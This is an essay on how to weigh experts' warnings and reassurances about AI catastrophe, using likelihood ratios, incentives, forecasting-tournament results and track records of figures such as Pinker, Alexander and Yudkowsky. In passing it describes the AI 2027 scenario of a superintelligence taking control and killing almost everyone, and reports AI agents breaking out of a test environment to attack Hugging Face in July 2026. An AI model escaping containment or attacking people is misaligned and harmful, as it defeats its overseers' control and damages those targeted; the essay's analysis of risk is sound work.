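A warning multiplies a reader's odds that AI will cause a catastrophe by the warning's likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability that the speaker would give the warning if AI were going to cause a catastrophe, divided by the probability that they would give it if AI were not.

Suppose a reader starts with a 5% estimate that AI is dangerous, or odds of 1 to 19. A habitual alarmist would warn about AI in 90% of dangerous worlds and 75% of safe ones. The ratio is 1.2, so the warning raises the estimate only to about 5.9%. A former sceptic would warn in 30% of dangerous worlds and 5% of safe ones. The ratio is 6, so this warning would raise the same 5% estimate to about 24%. The alarmist is three times as likely as the former sceptic to warn when AI is dangerous, but the alarmist's warning is much weaker evidence because it would probably have come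 even if AI were safe.

The same calculation works for people who say there is nothing to worry about.

| Speaker and statement | Dangerous worlds | Safe worlds | Estimate moves from 5% to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habitual alarmist warns | 90% | 75% | 5.9% |
| Former sceptic warns | 30% | 5% | 24% |
| Habitual dismisser reassures | 75% | 90% | 4.2% |
| Formerly alarmed person reassures | 5% | 30% | 0.9% |

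A predictable speaker is informative when they do something unexpected. The habitual alarmist stays quiet in 10% of dangerous worlds and 25% of safe ones, so their silence should lower the estimate to about 2.1%. If the habitual dismisser stopped reassuring people, the estimate should rise to about 11.6%.

These percentages are invented, and the results are sensitive to them. If the former sceptic would warn in 15% of safe worlds rather than 5%, the estimate rises to 9.5% instead of 24%. When someone warns, the figure for safe worlds is usually the hardest to judge, because the reader has to imagine what the speaker would say if AI were harmless. Knowing what else might lead a person to warn or reassure makes this easier.

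### Who enters the field and who gets heard

Many safety researchers were worried about AI before they entered the field, so they would be a worried group even if AI were safe. They may still have had good reasons for entering it. If someone studied the arguments and then changed careers, the change was evidence of risk, but each warning they give afterwards adds little to it.

Selection also partly explains the confidence of the people who build AI. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone is less likely to take a job making it more powerful, and a builder who comes to expect this may resign.

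Anthropic is an unusual case because it attracts AI developers who worry about the technology. Its founders left OpenAI in 2021 and, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), have long pitched the company as the more responsible one. International Business Times quotes an employee, Samuel Marks, as saying "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". This could be because senior staff know something that junior staff don't, or because the earliest recruits joined already afraid.

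News outlets and audiences then select among the people who speak. Suppose that out of 1,000 researchers, 20 would give a dramatic warning in a safe world and 60 in a dangerous one. If journalists quote the five most dramatic, the public hears five warnings either way and can't tell from them which world it is in. An editor who adds five equally vivid dismissals for balance repeats the mistake if those could also be found in either world. A researcher who puts the risk at 4%, with several conditions attached, may not be quoted at all.

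The size of a warning's audience is also poor evidence of how well founded the warning is. *I Agree With Jacob*, a blog post by paddo (2026), puts Jacob Coxon's resignation thread at 169 million views, 28 times the figure for Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI. Leike had co-led a safety team there, while Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Coxon posted his thread weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, when far more people were ready to listen.

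### Money, loyalty and favourite theories

Anyone who sells AI or owns shares in an AI company stands to gain if the public and regulators think AI is safe. Safety researchers often depend on donors who think it isn't, and an author who predicts the end of the world may sell more books than one who predicts moderate trouble. But the industry has far more money at stake. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 valued it at $1.5 trillion, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026), and no safety charity can offer its staff a share of anything comparable. Money is therefore a bigger reason to distrust reassurance from the industry than alarm from charities, though it is little reason to distrust a dismissive professor who owns no shares.

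Loyalty to a group can distort opinions even when no money is involved. An employee whose friends all expect a catastrophe may lose standing by doubting it, and so may an academic who takes extinction seriously in a department that finds the subject embarrassing. Loyalty can also give alarmed people a reason to carry on with their work. In *Scoop*, an interview by Mills (2026), Coxon says he sometimes sensed "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help to justify pushing ahead.

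People also become attached to theories they founded. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded an institute devoted to the dangers of superhuman AI and has argued about them for more than two decades. If he were wrong, much of his life's work would have been a mistake. Yann LeCun has long promoted an alternative to today's language models, and if they soon became powerful enough to threaten humanity, he would have to admit that he had underestimated them. Each would probably keep his view long after the evidence had turned against it, so his continued confidence is weak evidence for it. Their original reasons may still be good, since people who found a theory have usually thought about it for longer than anyone else.

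### When boldness pays

Even forecasters with no stake in the outcome may want attention. *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) models how this could affect economic forecasts.

Suppose everyone expects the economy to grow by 2%, and one forecaster then receives private information that points to 6%. If the information is as reliable as the common expectation, the honest forecast is 4%. Now suppose many forecasters compete for a prize that goes to whoever comes closest. A forecast of 4% has the best chance of being right, but many rivals are clustered nearer to 2%. By forecasting slightly more than 4%, the forecaster loses almost no chance of being right and would share the prize with fewer people.

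In the equilibrium of this contest, forecasters give their private information a weight of

C = (√(τ² + 4ντ) − τ) / 2ν

where τ is the precision of the private information and ν is the precision of the common expectation (precision is one divided by the variance). The honest weight would be τ / (τ + ν). When the two precisions are equal, the honest weight is 0.5 and the contest weight is about 0.62, so the forecaster announces about 4.5% growth instead of 4%.

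In Ottaviani and Sørensen's other model, the incentive runs in the opposite direction. There is no prize, and forecasters want people to think they are well informed. The audience sees how the economy actually grew, works out what private information each forecaster must have had, and judges how accurate it was. The forecaster in the example expects growth of about 4%, so would rather appear to have had information pointing to 4% than to 6%. If the audience takes forecasts at face value, the forecaster can give that impression by announcing 3%. Once the audience understands this tactic, it stops working, and forecasts become vaguer instead of biased.

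Which effect is stronger depends on the forecasters and how people reward them. Forecasters who know they are talented have a reason to exaggerate even without a contest. Ottaviani and Sørensen also cite two studies of real forecasts in which high forecasts tended to be too high, which is consistent with a contest. A later handbook chapter, *Forecasters’ Objectives and Strategies* (2015), notes that the most accurate forecaster gets a disproportionate share of public attention, so coming first is rewarded much more than coming second.

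A contest like this gives researchers an incentive to exaggerate how far their estimates of the risk are from the consensus, whether they think it is higher or lower. A reader who suspects this should move both high and low estimates back towards the consensus. The correction can only be rough for AI, because the models depend on everybody eventually seeing the outcome, and after human extinction nobody would be left to reward a correct prediction. Researchers who announce a bold p(doom) get attention before the outcome is known, and they may not have to answer for a mistake for decades.

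### Pressure towards the middle

Climate science shows how experts can understate a danger. In 2013, *Climate change prediction*, by Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, reviewed comparisons between later measurements and the forecasts of the IPCC, the United Nations' climate panel. In 2001, the panel had predicted that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006. Temperature forecasts were mostly about right. The panel's first report erred on the high side, but most later errors were underestimates.

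Climate scientists' forecasts mostly erred toward understatement, even though critics had often accused the scientists of exaggerating to win attention and funding, a plausible motive. Brysse and colleagues suggest that scientists tend to "err on the side of least drama" because their profession values restraint, which leads them to demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a dull one.

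Scientists also remember what happens to people who raise false alarms. In February 1992, NASA warned that a large hole might open in the ozone layer over the Arctic that spring. The chemistry was sound, but the late winter was warmer than expected and no hole appeared. Newspapers accused the agency of crying wolf, and a spokesman said NASA would not issue another press release until it had a complete story. Jonathan Shanklin, who had helped discover the Antarctic ozone hole, told researchers in 2009 that scientists' own best guesses about climate change were often more pessimistic than those in the IPCC's reports.

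The effect may be stronger in groups. When the IPCC wrote its 2007 report, it knew that its models could not predict how fast polar ice would flow into the sea, so it left out any future change in that speed. It projected a sea-level rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by 2100, while some individual scientists soon afterwards gave figures as high as two metres.

This is evidence of a tendency, but it isn't very strong. It covers only a few quantities, and a model that lacks part of the physics of ice can produce low estimates even if nobody is afraid of making dramatic claims. Brysse and colleagues accept that several causes probably contributed.

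If AI researchers behave in the same way, their joint reports should sound milder than they do individually. Yoshua Bengio has compared the current path to "playing Russian roulette with humanity". He also chairs the International AI Safety Report, and according to International Business Times, its 2026 edition found that current systems cannot take control of humanity. The two statements are consistent because his fear concerns future systems, but someone who read only the first would come away much more alarmed than someone who read only the second. Caution can also moderate what dismissive experts say. A researcher who privately puts the risk at one in a million may tell a journalist that it is "low but worth studying" because outright dismissal could look reckless.

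Coxon claims that people at the leading companies also hold back. In posts reproduced in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, he wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible", but that he hears the same people express fear privately. If he is right, readers should assume that insiders are more worried than they sound in public. But outsiders can't check private conversations, and frightened talk may be as habitual inside Anthropic as calm talk is outside it. Some insiders also express alarm publicly. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of a civilisational catastrophe at 10 to 25%.

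CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that nearly a third of the company's 335-page prospectus, the document it had to publish before selling shares, covers risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". SpaceX used 38 of more than 250 pages for risks, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, which also notes that companies must disclose risks before they sell shares. A company with good lawyers might therefore warn of catastrophe even if its executives considered the danger remote.

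Still, the disclosure was unusual. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* relays a Reuters report that few companies, if any, had ever suggested their product could lead to human extinction. But the alarmed blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the filing plays down the danger because it mentions existential risk only briefly and treats most problems of controlling AI as ordinary ones. That fits Coxon's claim that the companies sound calmer in public, though a less worried reader might find the same passages alarming enough.

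### Whether the September warnings were marketing

When Coxon resigned, he insisted that the fear inside the companies was "not a marketing stunt". Fortune reports that sceptics have seen the industry's talk of threats to humanity as a way to make its products seem all-powerful. The newsletter Big Technology adds that whistleblowers may also have a personal motive, since speaking out can help their careers. These explanations imply different winners and losers.

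| Explanation | Expected costs | Expected gains |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing for the company | Speakers lose little, because their employer approves | The company wins customers and investors |
| Self-promotion | Speakers give up less than they hope to gain | Speakers win fame, jobs or book deals |
| Sincere fear | Some speakers accept real losses | Speakers may gain, but would have spoken anyway |

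Mills reports that Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested. He kept shares in OpenAI, but he accused OpenAI as well, which risked lowering their value. This is hard to reconcile with marketing for either company.

His later behaviour is harder to interpret. The Standard reports that in November he called his OpenAI stake "blood money" but said he liked money. After people ridiculed him, he promised to give its full value to unnamed AI safety organisations. The promise would have been better evidence of sincerity before the ridicule, because afterwards even someone who cared only about his reputation would have had a reason to make it. His plan to work for a non-profit is consistent with sincere fear, but Big Technology lists jobs at anti-AI lobby groups, podcast appearances and book deals among the rewards for whistleblowers.

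The warnings created a political risk for the companies. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon and said he would introduce legislation to pause AI development. Big Technology argues that pauses and slowdowns could cost so much that the warnings, if they were marketing, were a massive failure. That judgment looks premature, since Anthropic's share sale was the largest ever. But the sale doesn't show that the warnings helped, because nobody knows what investors would have paid without them.

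Evan Hubinger gave up less than Coxon. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reports that he reassured the public that Anthropic was "trying its best", which an employer would be glad to hear. But he also wrote that the company had no plan yet for making a superintelligence safe and was not clearly on track to find one, which no company would choose to advertise. Amodei then said that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, so Hubinger's frankness probably did him little harm. Amodei's agreement doesn't show which explanation is right either, since he might have said it out of conviction or to protect the company's image.

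Company marketing is the explanation that fits the evidence worst. Self-promotion and sincere fear are harder to separate, and both may motivate the same person. But even proof that the speakers were sincere would not show that they were right.

Whether such a warning is sincere or marketing affects how much it should change a reader's estimate of the danger, but much less than the heated argument over motives would suggest. Suppose a sincere employee would give the warning in 60% of dangerous worlds and 30% of safe ones, while a marketing campaign would produce it in every world. A reader who, before hearing the warning, puts the probability of danger at 5% and considers sincerity and marketing equally likely should move to about 6%. A reader who also starts at 5% but is certain of sincerity should move to 9.5%.

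### People who changed their minds

A statement against the speaker's interest is useful for the same reason as a concession to the other camp. Coxon made such a statement when he told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors and that his concern was about the future. This admission weakens his accusation, so he had little reason to make it unless he believed it.

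Changing one's mind in public often requires a similar sacrifice. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of a technology that rests partly on his own research. Bengio also became much more alarmed that year, despite a similar attachment to the field. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a long critique of Yudkowsky's institute in 2012, but in 2016 he announced that he had come to see AI risk as far more important. He later joined Anthropic, where his wife, Daniela Amodei, is president. He therefore has a financial interest now that he couldn't have had in 2016, before the company existed.

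Before he changed his mind, Hinton thought that machines smarter than people were at least 30 to 50 years away. International Business Times quotes Bengio as saying that people had expected AI to take "decades or centuries" but it might take only a few years. Both men might have revised their timelines even if AI were safe, because impressive systems would still have arrived early. Their change of mind is therefore better evidence that AI is progressing quickly than that it will turn against people.

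Converts are also much more visible than people who never change their minds. A reader who hears warnings from three former sceptics like the one in the table, each with a ratio of 6, and treats them as independent would raise their estimate of the danger from 5% to about 92%. But if the three came from a group of 100 sceptics, each with a 5% chance of becoming alarmed in a safe world and a 30% chance in a dangerous one, we would expect five converts in a safe world and 30 in a dangerous one. Finding only three would be strong evidence that the world is safe, so the reader should have lowered their estimate.

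People who become less worried may be even harder to notice. A safety researcher who decides that the danger is small can take up another subject without making news. It is safer to look at whole groups, because their results don't depend on which converts became famous. The median answer in the AI Impacts survey doubled in a year, though the respondents were not all the same both times. Few participants in the 2022 tournament changed their minds.

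### What a motive does to an argument

A speaker's motive weakens a statement as evidence when the reader has to take it on trust. When Coxon describes what executives told him privately, the reader relies almost entirely on his honesty and memory. The same is true when an engineer with valuable shares says that nothing in the company's unreleased systems worries them. If the reader learns that either speaker had a strong reason to make the statement whether or not it was true, its likelihood ratio moves towards 1.

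An argument is different, because other people can check its premises and whether its conclusion follows. Coxon also argues that companies in a race are under pressure to cut corners on oversight. He might be saying so to get a book deal, but that wouldn't make the pressure any weaker. A reader can check his claim against how companies behave in other races or how they divide their resources. For example, Anthropic has said that about 6% of the computing power for its AI research went to safety work in a sample week in July 2026. Likewise, if a chip company's chief executive argues that current systems make too many mistakes to carry out a long plan, anyone with access to the systems can test this, and the executive's shares don't affect the result.

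Motives still affect which arguments people hear. An advocate can mislead an audience without lying by leaving out anything that counts against their position. Each argument may be sound while the collection gives a false picture. Someone who has heard five sound arguments from a paid advocate should therefore ask what an equally well-paid opponent would have added before deciding how much those arguments prove.

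## What track records show about the alarmed and the dismissive

A forecast that has been scored against what happened is useful evidence whatever the forecaster's motives, which is partly why Goldman thought track records might be the best guide a non-expert has. No one has a track record of predicting human extinction, but people in both camps have been predicting AI progress for years, and we now know how some of those predictions turned out.

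### The tournament's first results

In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (September 2025), the Forecasting Research Institute reported how participants in its 2022 tournament had done so far. Of the 172 questions, 38 had known answers. These 38 covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons.

AI progressed faster than either group expected. The table gives the average probability each group assigned to what happened on three benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems) and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

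| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the mathematical olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on all four, though they gave every outcome less than even odds. They gave the olympiad result 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying the four likelihood ratios gives about 65 in the experts' favour if the results were independent. They probably weren't, because the same improvement in language models raised all the scores. If we count them as one result, the ratio is closer to 2.5.

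Even the larger ratio would not change a reader's p(doom) much. A reader who gives equal weight to the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI specialists' 3% gets a mean of 1.7%. A ratio of 2.5 raises the mean to about 2.3%, and a ratio of 65 raises it to just under 3%. Shifting weight between the groups cannot raise it above 3%, although both groups' estimates might be too low.

The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 320,000 and the experts 600,000. So the experts may have done better on AI because specialists tend to expect fast progress in their own fields, and AI happened to progress fast.

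Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, about the distance between the 50th and the 3rd percentile.

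The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasters, which is good evidence for pooling forecasts on questions like these. But individuals failed to beat either of two very simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Even the median forecast did not beat the trend algorithm. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly.

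### Short-run accuracy and long-run fears

The tournament's organisers wanted to know whether good forecasters view existential risk differently from bad ones. The correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

These results therefore don't show that good forecasters are more or less worried about AI than bad ones. Superforecasters still have the earlier records that earned them the name, but their results on these 38 questions are no extra reason to trust their low estimates of AI risk, because the more worried experts did just as well.

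Forecasting skill may still matter for judging long-run risk, because 38 questions measure skill poorly, which makes a real relationship hard to detect. Suppose the true correlation between skill and risk estimates were 0.25, but skill explained only 30% of the variation in people's scores. The expected correlation between scores and risk estimates would be 0.25 × √0.3, or about 0.14. With 169 participants, chance can produce a correlation of that size in either direction, so the study could have missed a modest relationship, though probably not a strong one.

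Without a correlation, accuracy on these questions doesn't help us find out whose long-run estimates are wrong. But some estimates may still be better than others. If the true risk is 3%, someone who says 0.01% is badly wrong, however well they predicted the price of hydrogen.

### Pinker's doubts about language models

Scott Alexander, in his reply to Steven Pinker's open letter, accuses Pinker of having doubted at each stage since 2019 that language models would get much more intelligent than they already were.

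Gary Marcus had noticed that GPT-2 and GPT-3 failed at simple problems, such as counting the trophies on a table after somebody adds one to the two already there. In 2022, Alexander predicted that larger models would stop making such mistakes, while Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. GPT-4 got the trophy problem right. In 2023, Pinker pointed out that current models couldn't work out that a person who was alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon. He wrote of the technology, "I doubt it will improve exponentially". Later models improved a great deal, and Alexander credits an unreleased OpenAI model with solving the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids move.

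Pinker was one of several prominent doubters. In *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*, Aaronson recalls that Pinker, Marcus, Ernest Davis and Douglas Hofstadter were on the whole more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while he and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities. The blunders turned out to be a poor guide to what the next models would do.

Pinker has admitted to part of this. According to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese news report on his September letter, he concedes that he underestimated how capable language models would become and didn't expect AI companies to release products so recklessly. The second admission may matter more for the risk, since a capable system is more dangerous if its developers are careless. He deserves credit for making both admissions in a letter arguing that people exaggerate the danger.

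The size of Pinker's errors is harder to judge, because "I doubt" isn't a probability. The Brier penalty for being wrong is 0.49 if he meant a 30% chance, and 0.96, close to the maximum of 1, if he meant 2%. "Exponentially" is also vague, so a defender could say that a model can get much better without improving exponentially. Alexander, who selected the quotations, was angry with Pinker and had no reason to look for statements that had aged well.

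In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), Pinker suggested that bets should be about "verifiable predictions" instead of the votes of a debate audience. That is a good standard, but his own claim that most doom scenarios are "preposterous" doesn't meet it. A reader can't tell how much a large AI disaster in the next ten years would surprise him.

In 2022, Alexander was right when several well-known scholars were wrong. He extended a trend, the strategy that the tournament's participants failed to beat. His success supports his argument that later models will keep improving, but it gives much less support to his estimate of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity, which according to Pinker has ranged from one in five to one in three.

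### AI 2027 and its dates

Alexander also helped write a forecast that predicted faster progress than has occurred so far. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI development speeds up until a superintelligent system takes control. In one of its two endings, the system kills almost everyone.

In his November reply, Pinker points out that 2027 was only about six weeks away and that the authors had called it their "modal (most likely) year". That is the year in which AI overtakes people, not the year of extinction; the passage he quotes from the scenario puts the killing in mid-2030. Pinker also mentions that the authors' median dates were "somewhat longer". The most likely single year can be earlier than the median if a forecaster also gives some probability to many later years. For example, someone might give 2027 a 20% chance, more than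 any other year, and still think the event will probably come after 2030.

The authors graded their predictions for 2025 in February 2026. They found that the quantities they had forecast were advancing at very roughly 65% of the predicted pace, and that most of their qualitative predictions were on schedule. At that pace, the developments they described for the 33 months between publication and the end of 2027 would take about 51 months, until about the middle of 2029.

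*AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred, but it was right that progress would be rapid. The forecasters' medians already implied that events would probably run behind the scenario. They graded themselves, which is a reason for caution, but they also published numbers that other people could check. A critic who predicts only that AI is "overhyped" gives readers nothing comparable to grade. Specific forecasts usually produce more visible mistakes than vague ones, so a reader who counts only mistakes will end up trusting the vaguest forecasters.

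### The case against Yudkowsky's record

Eliezer Yudkowsky has been forecasting for much longer. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, argues that people shouldn't defer to Yudkowsky more than to any other smart person who has thought about AI risk for a long time. Garfinkel put the risk of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century in the low to middle single digits, so he wasn't dismissing the danger.

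His two clearest examples are old predictions that did not come true. In 1999, when Yudkowsky was about 20, he guessed that advanced nanotechnology, which would build machines atom by atom, would arrive "no later than 2010", and he expected it to cause human extinction by default. In 2001, he thought his small team could build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.

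In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined a small team with a few deep insights writing a program in a basement. The program would improve itself and quickly become enormously powerful, without much computing power. Hanson thought Yudkowsky underrated computing power and data. Garfinkel considers Hanson's view closer to what happened, since AI companies now use vast amounts of both. But Hanson didn't foresee today's methods either, and he praised Cyc, an attempt to give a computer common sense by writing down facts and rules, which now looks like a dead end.

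Garfinkel's account of the debate shows how a retelling can make a forecast sound more extreme. He writes that Yudkowsky considered it at least plausible that economic output would grow by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week. In a footnote, Garfinkel gives Yudkowsky's actual reply that the figure "doesn't sound right" except for the last stage, after the AI has nanotechnology. Before that, Yudkowsky expected some number of years of progress. Garfinkel responds that the forecast would still be very extreme with a smaller number and some delay, which seems fair.

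Garfinkel's other examples criticize Yudkowsky's arguments. Yudkowsky recalls that around the early 2010s he put the chance of doom at about 50%. Garfinkel thinks the case for doom still had large gaps then and relied on a very sudden jump in AI ability. He also thinks Yudkowsky put too much weight on theorems about how a rational agent must choose, which may imply little about how real AI systems will behave. Unlike the nanotechnology forecast, these examples can't be counted as failed predictions. They count against Yudkowsky only if Garfinkel is right about the arguments, and he acknowledges that people dispute this.

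#### How Garfinkel chose his examples

Garfinkel called the examples in his post "cherry-picked" from the start and said a full survey would look better for Yudkowsky. After a long online discussion, he added that failing to explain how he had found them was a significant oversight. Some years earlier, he had read old papers, blog posts and mailing lists and come away with a poor impression of Yudkowsky's forecasts, and when he wrote the post he used the examples that came to mind. He had first planned to claim that a dramatic and overconfident belief had guided Yudkowsky's work at every stage of his career, but dropped the claim because he wasn't sure he could defend it. He also said he might now leave out the example about rational choice.

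We can't work out an error rate from a list of errors without knowing the total number of predictions. A critic could find half a dozen embarrassing examples from someone who got 30 of 300 predictions wrong as easily as from someone who got 200 wrong. Alexander's list of Pinker's mistakes has the same weakness. To compare the two men, somebody would have to collect all their predictions about AI, or a random sample, and have judges score them without knowing who made each one.

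A fuller record would also include successes. In 2022, Yudkowsky put the chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the mathematical olympiad by 2025 at 16% or more, while Paul Christiano put it at about 8%. Yudkowsky still thought it unlikely, but he gave the actual outcome about seven times the probability that the tournament's superforecasters did. This should count in his favour, just as the nanotechnology forecast counts against him.

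#### What Garfinkel still defends

Despite these concessions, Garfinkel maintains that Yudkowsky's record suggests a substantial bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions. Critics had compared the nanotechnology forecast to a silly high school essay. Garfinkel replies that very few young people found an organisation because they expect a technology to kill everyone within about a decade. The old forecast also closely resembles Yudkowsky's present one. That is a good reason to give it more weight than its age would suggest, though one failure from 1999 is weak evidence of how a person reasons in his forties.

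Garfinkel also denies that the first person to take an idea seriously must be a reliable judge of it. For example, he doesn't assume that the first person to consider whether COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory is now the best person to say whether it did. A pioneer may have been early because they saw something others missed, or because they needed less evidence than they should have. Pioneers also have less opportunity to show open-mindedness than people who were dismissive and then changed their minds. All else being equal, Garfinkel would still defer somewhat more to pioneers, since they have had more time to think.

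Yudkowsky persuaded many people to work on AI safety, and Garfinkel thinks the effect has probably been very positive. But he doesn't think this influence is a reason to defer to Yudkowsky, and he would trust Yudkowsky's estimates just as much if the same writings had gone unread. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, replied that almost everyone who does pioneering work has a mixed record, and that such people are most useful for identifying which ideas to take seriously.

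### When a correct prediction is a bad sign

People often become famous for predicting one event that surprised everyone else. Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, show that this kind of success can be a sign of poor judgement. They derive this from a formal model, and it fits data from two laboratory experiments and the Wall Street Journal's survey of professional economic forecasters. In the survey, the economists with the best records of predicting extreme outcomes tended to be less accurate overall.

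Reckless forecasters make extreme predictions more often, so they are more likely to have made one when an extreme event happens. Suppose 80 forecasters are careful and 20 are reckless. A careful forecaster predicts a crash in 15% of the years that have one and in 1% of the others. A reckless forecaster predicts one in 40% of crash years and 30% of the others. When a crash comes, 12 careful forecasters and 8 reckless ones will have predicted it, so the reckless make up 40% of those who were right, though they are only 20% of all forecasters.

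The kind of forecaster matters. A predicted crash has a 44% chance of happening if the forecaster is careful, but less than a 7% chance if the forecaster is reckless.

In this example, careful forecasters are still a majority of those who were right. If the two groups had started out equal in size, reckless forecasters would have been a large majority. The remedy is to look at all of a forecaster's predictions, including the years when they predicted a crash and none happened.

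The same caution applies to both ends of the AI debate. Someone who announced in 2019 that machines would soon win medals in mathematics may have understood the technology unusually well, or may predict a breakthrough every year. Likewise, someone who correctly predicted that a heavily advertised AI product would fail may predict that every product will fail. Yudkowsky's olympiad forecast is less open to this objection because he gave a probability rather than making a bold announcement, but a single forecast still shows little about his general judgement.

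### How test questions become weights

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who works on risk, developed the classical model, which scores all experts on the same questions. Experts first answer test questions from their own field whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. For each quantity, such as next year's electricity demand, an expert gives three values. The true value should have a 5% chance of being below the first, 50% for the second and 95% for the third.

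These three values divide the possible answers into four intervals. If an expert is well calibrated, about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers should fall into them. Call these expected shares pᵢ and the shares that actually occur sᵢ. The gap between them is

I = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

where an empty interval contributes zero. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by bad luck alone, have a gap at least this large. With N test questions, statisticians find it by comparing 2N × I with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

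An expert could get a good calibration score by giving extremely wide ranges, so Cooke's method also rewards precision. An information score measures how concentrated the expert's distributions are compared with a very spread-out one. The expert's weight is the calibration score multiplied by the information score, or zero if the calibration score is below a chosen cut-off.

Suppose three experts each answer 20 test questions. The first expert's four intervals contain 1, 8, 10 and 1 of the true answers, the second's contain 3, 7, 7 and 3, and the third's contain 5 each. The information scores are invented.

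| Expert | True answers outside the 90% range | Calibration score | Information score | Share of the total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 of 20 | 0.97 | 1.0 | 86% |
| Second | 6 of 20 | 0.10 | 1.5 | 14% |
| Third | 10 of 20 | 0.00014 | 2.5 | 0.03% |

The third expert sounds the most precise but gets almost no weight, and would get none with a cut-off of 0.05. The calculation doesn't use fame, job title or p(doom), so it treats alarmed and dismissive experts alike.

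Suitable test questions are hard to find for AI risk. Cooke's method assumes that people who do well on the test will also do well on the question of interest. This is reasonable if the test covers a volcano's past eruptions and the real question is about its next one. Forecasting benchmark scores is much less like forecasting human extinction. The tournament results also give no sign that weighting people by accuracy would change the overall estimate of risk. If accuracy is unrelated to people's risk estimates, giving accurate people more weight will leave the average about the same, apart from random variation.

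Performance weights would be more useful for parts of the dispute that resemble the test questions. A government could use them to decide whose forecast of next year's AI capabilities to plan around. It could then estimate the consequences of those capabilities another way.

### From capabilities to catastrophe

Most AI forecasts scored so far are about what AI systems will be able to do and when. A p(doom) also depends on whether very capable systems will pursue harmful goals and whether people can stop them.

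Suppose one expert gives a 90% chance that AI will outperform people at nearly everything by 2040, and a 2% chance that this would lead to catastrophe. Another puts these chances at 40% and 50%. If we ignore other routes to disaster, the first has a p(doom) of 1.8% and the second 20%. If AI does reach that level, the first expert will have made the better forecast of capabilities, and the second expert's p(doom) will have risen to 50%. A reader who then trusts the first expert on everything will move towards the 2% estimate of catastrophe, although AI reaching that level is no evidence that it is safe.

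Being wrong about capabilities can therefore make a person's p(doom) too high or too low, but it doesn't show that they are wrong about the danger. Pinker underestimated language models, but he could still be right that capable systems won't try to dominate people. If AI progresses at 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, its catastrophe would come later but would not necessarily be less likely.

The absence of a catastrophe so far is also weaker evidence against alarmed experts than it seems. Suppose a dismissive expert gives a 0.1% chance of extinction within ten years and an alarmed one gives 10%. If humanity survives the decade, the likelihood ratio in favour of the dismissive expert is 0.999 / 0.9, or about 1.1. The ratio would be about 100 if the alarmed expert had given a 99% chance. Survival is strong evidence only against people who were nearly certain and gave a date. Yudkowsky's nanotechnology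 forecast came close to meeting both conditions, but survival so far is not strong evidence against his present claim about superhuman AI, because nobody has built it yet.

Smaller accidents might provide a better test. Anyone who said before July 2026 that AI agents would not break out of a test environment and attack a real company was wrong. But many people who expect humanity to survive also expect accidents, so the attack on Hugging Face is only weak evidence about whether they or the people who expect extinction are right. IT之家 reports that Pinker lists insufficiently restrained AI agents among the risks he takes seriously, along with bioterrorism and cyberattacks. He wrote two months after the attack, so this isn't evidence of foresight, but it shows that his low estimate of the risk of extinction is compatible with such events.

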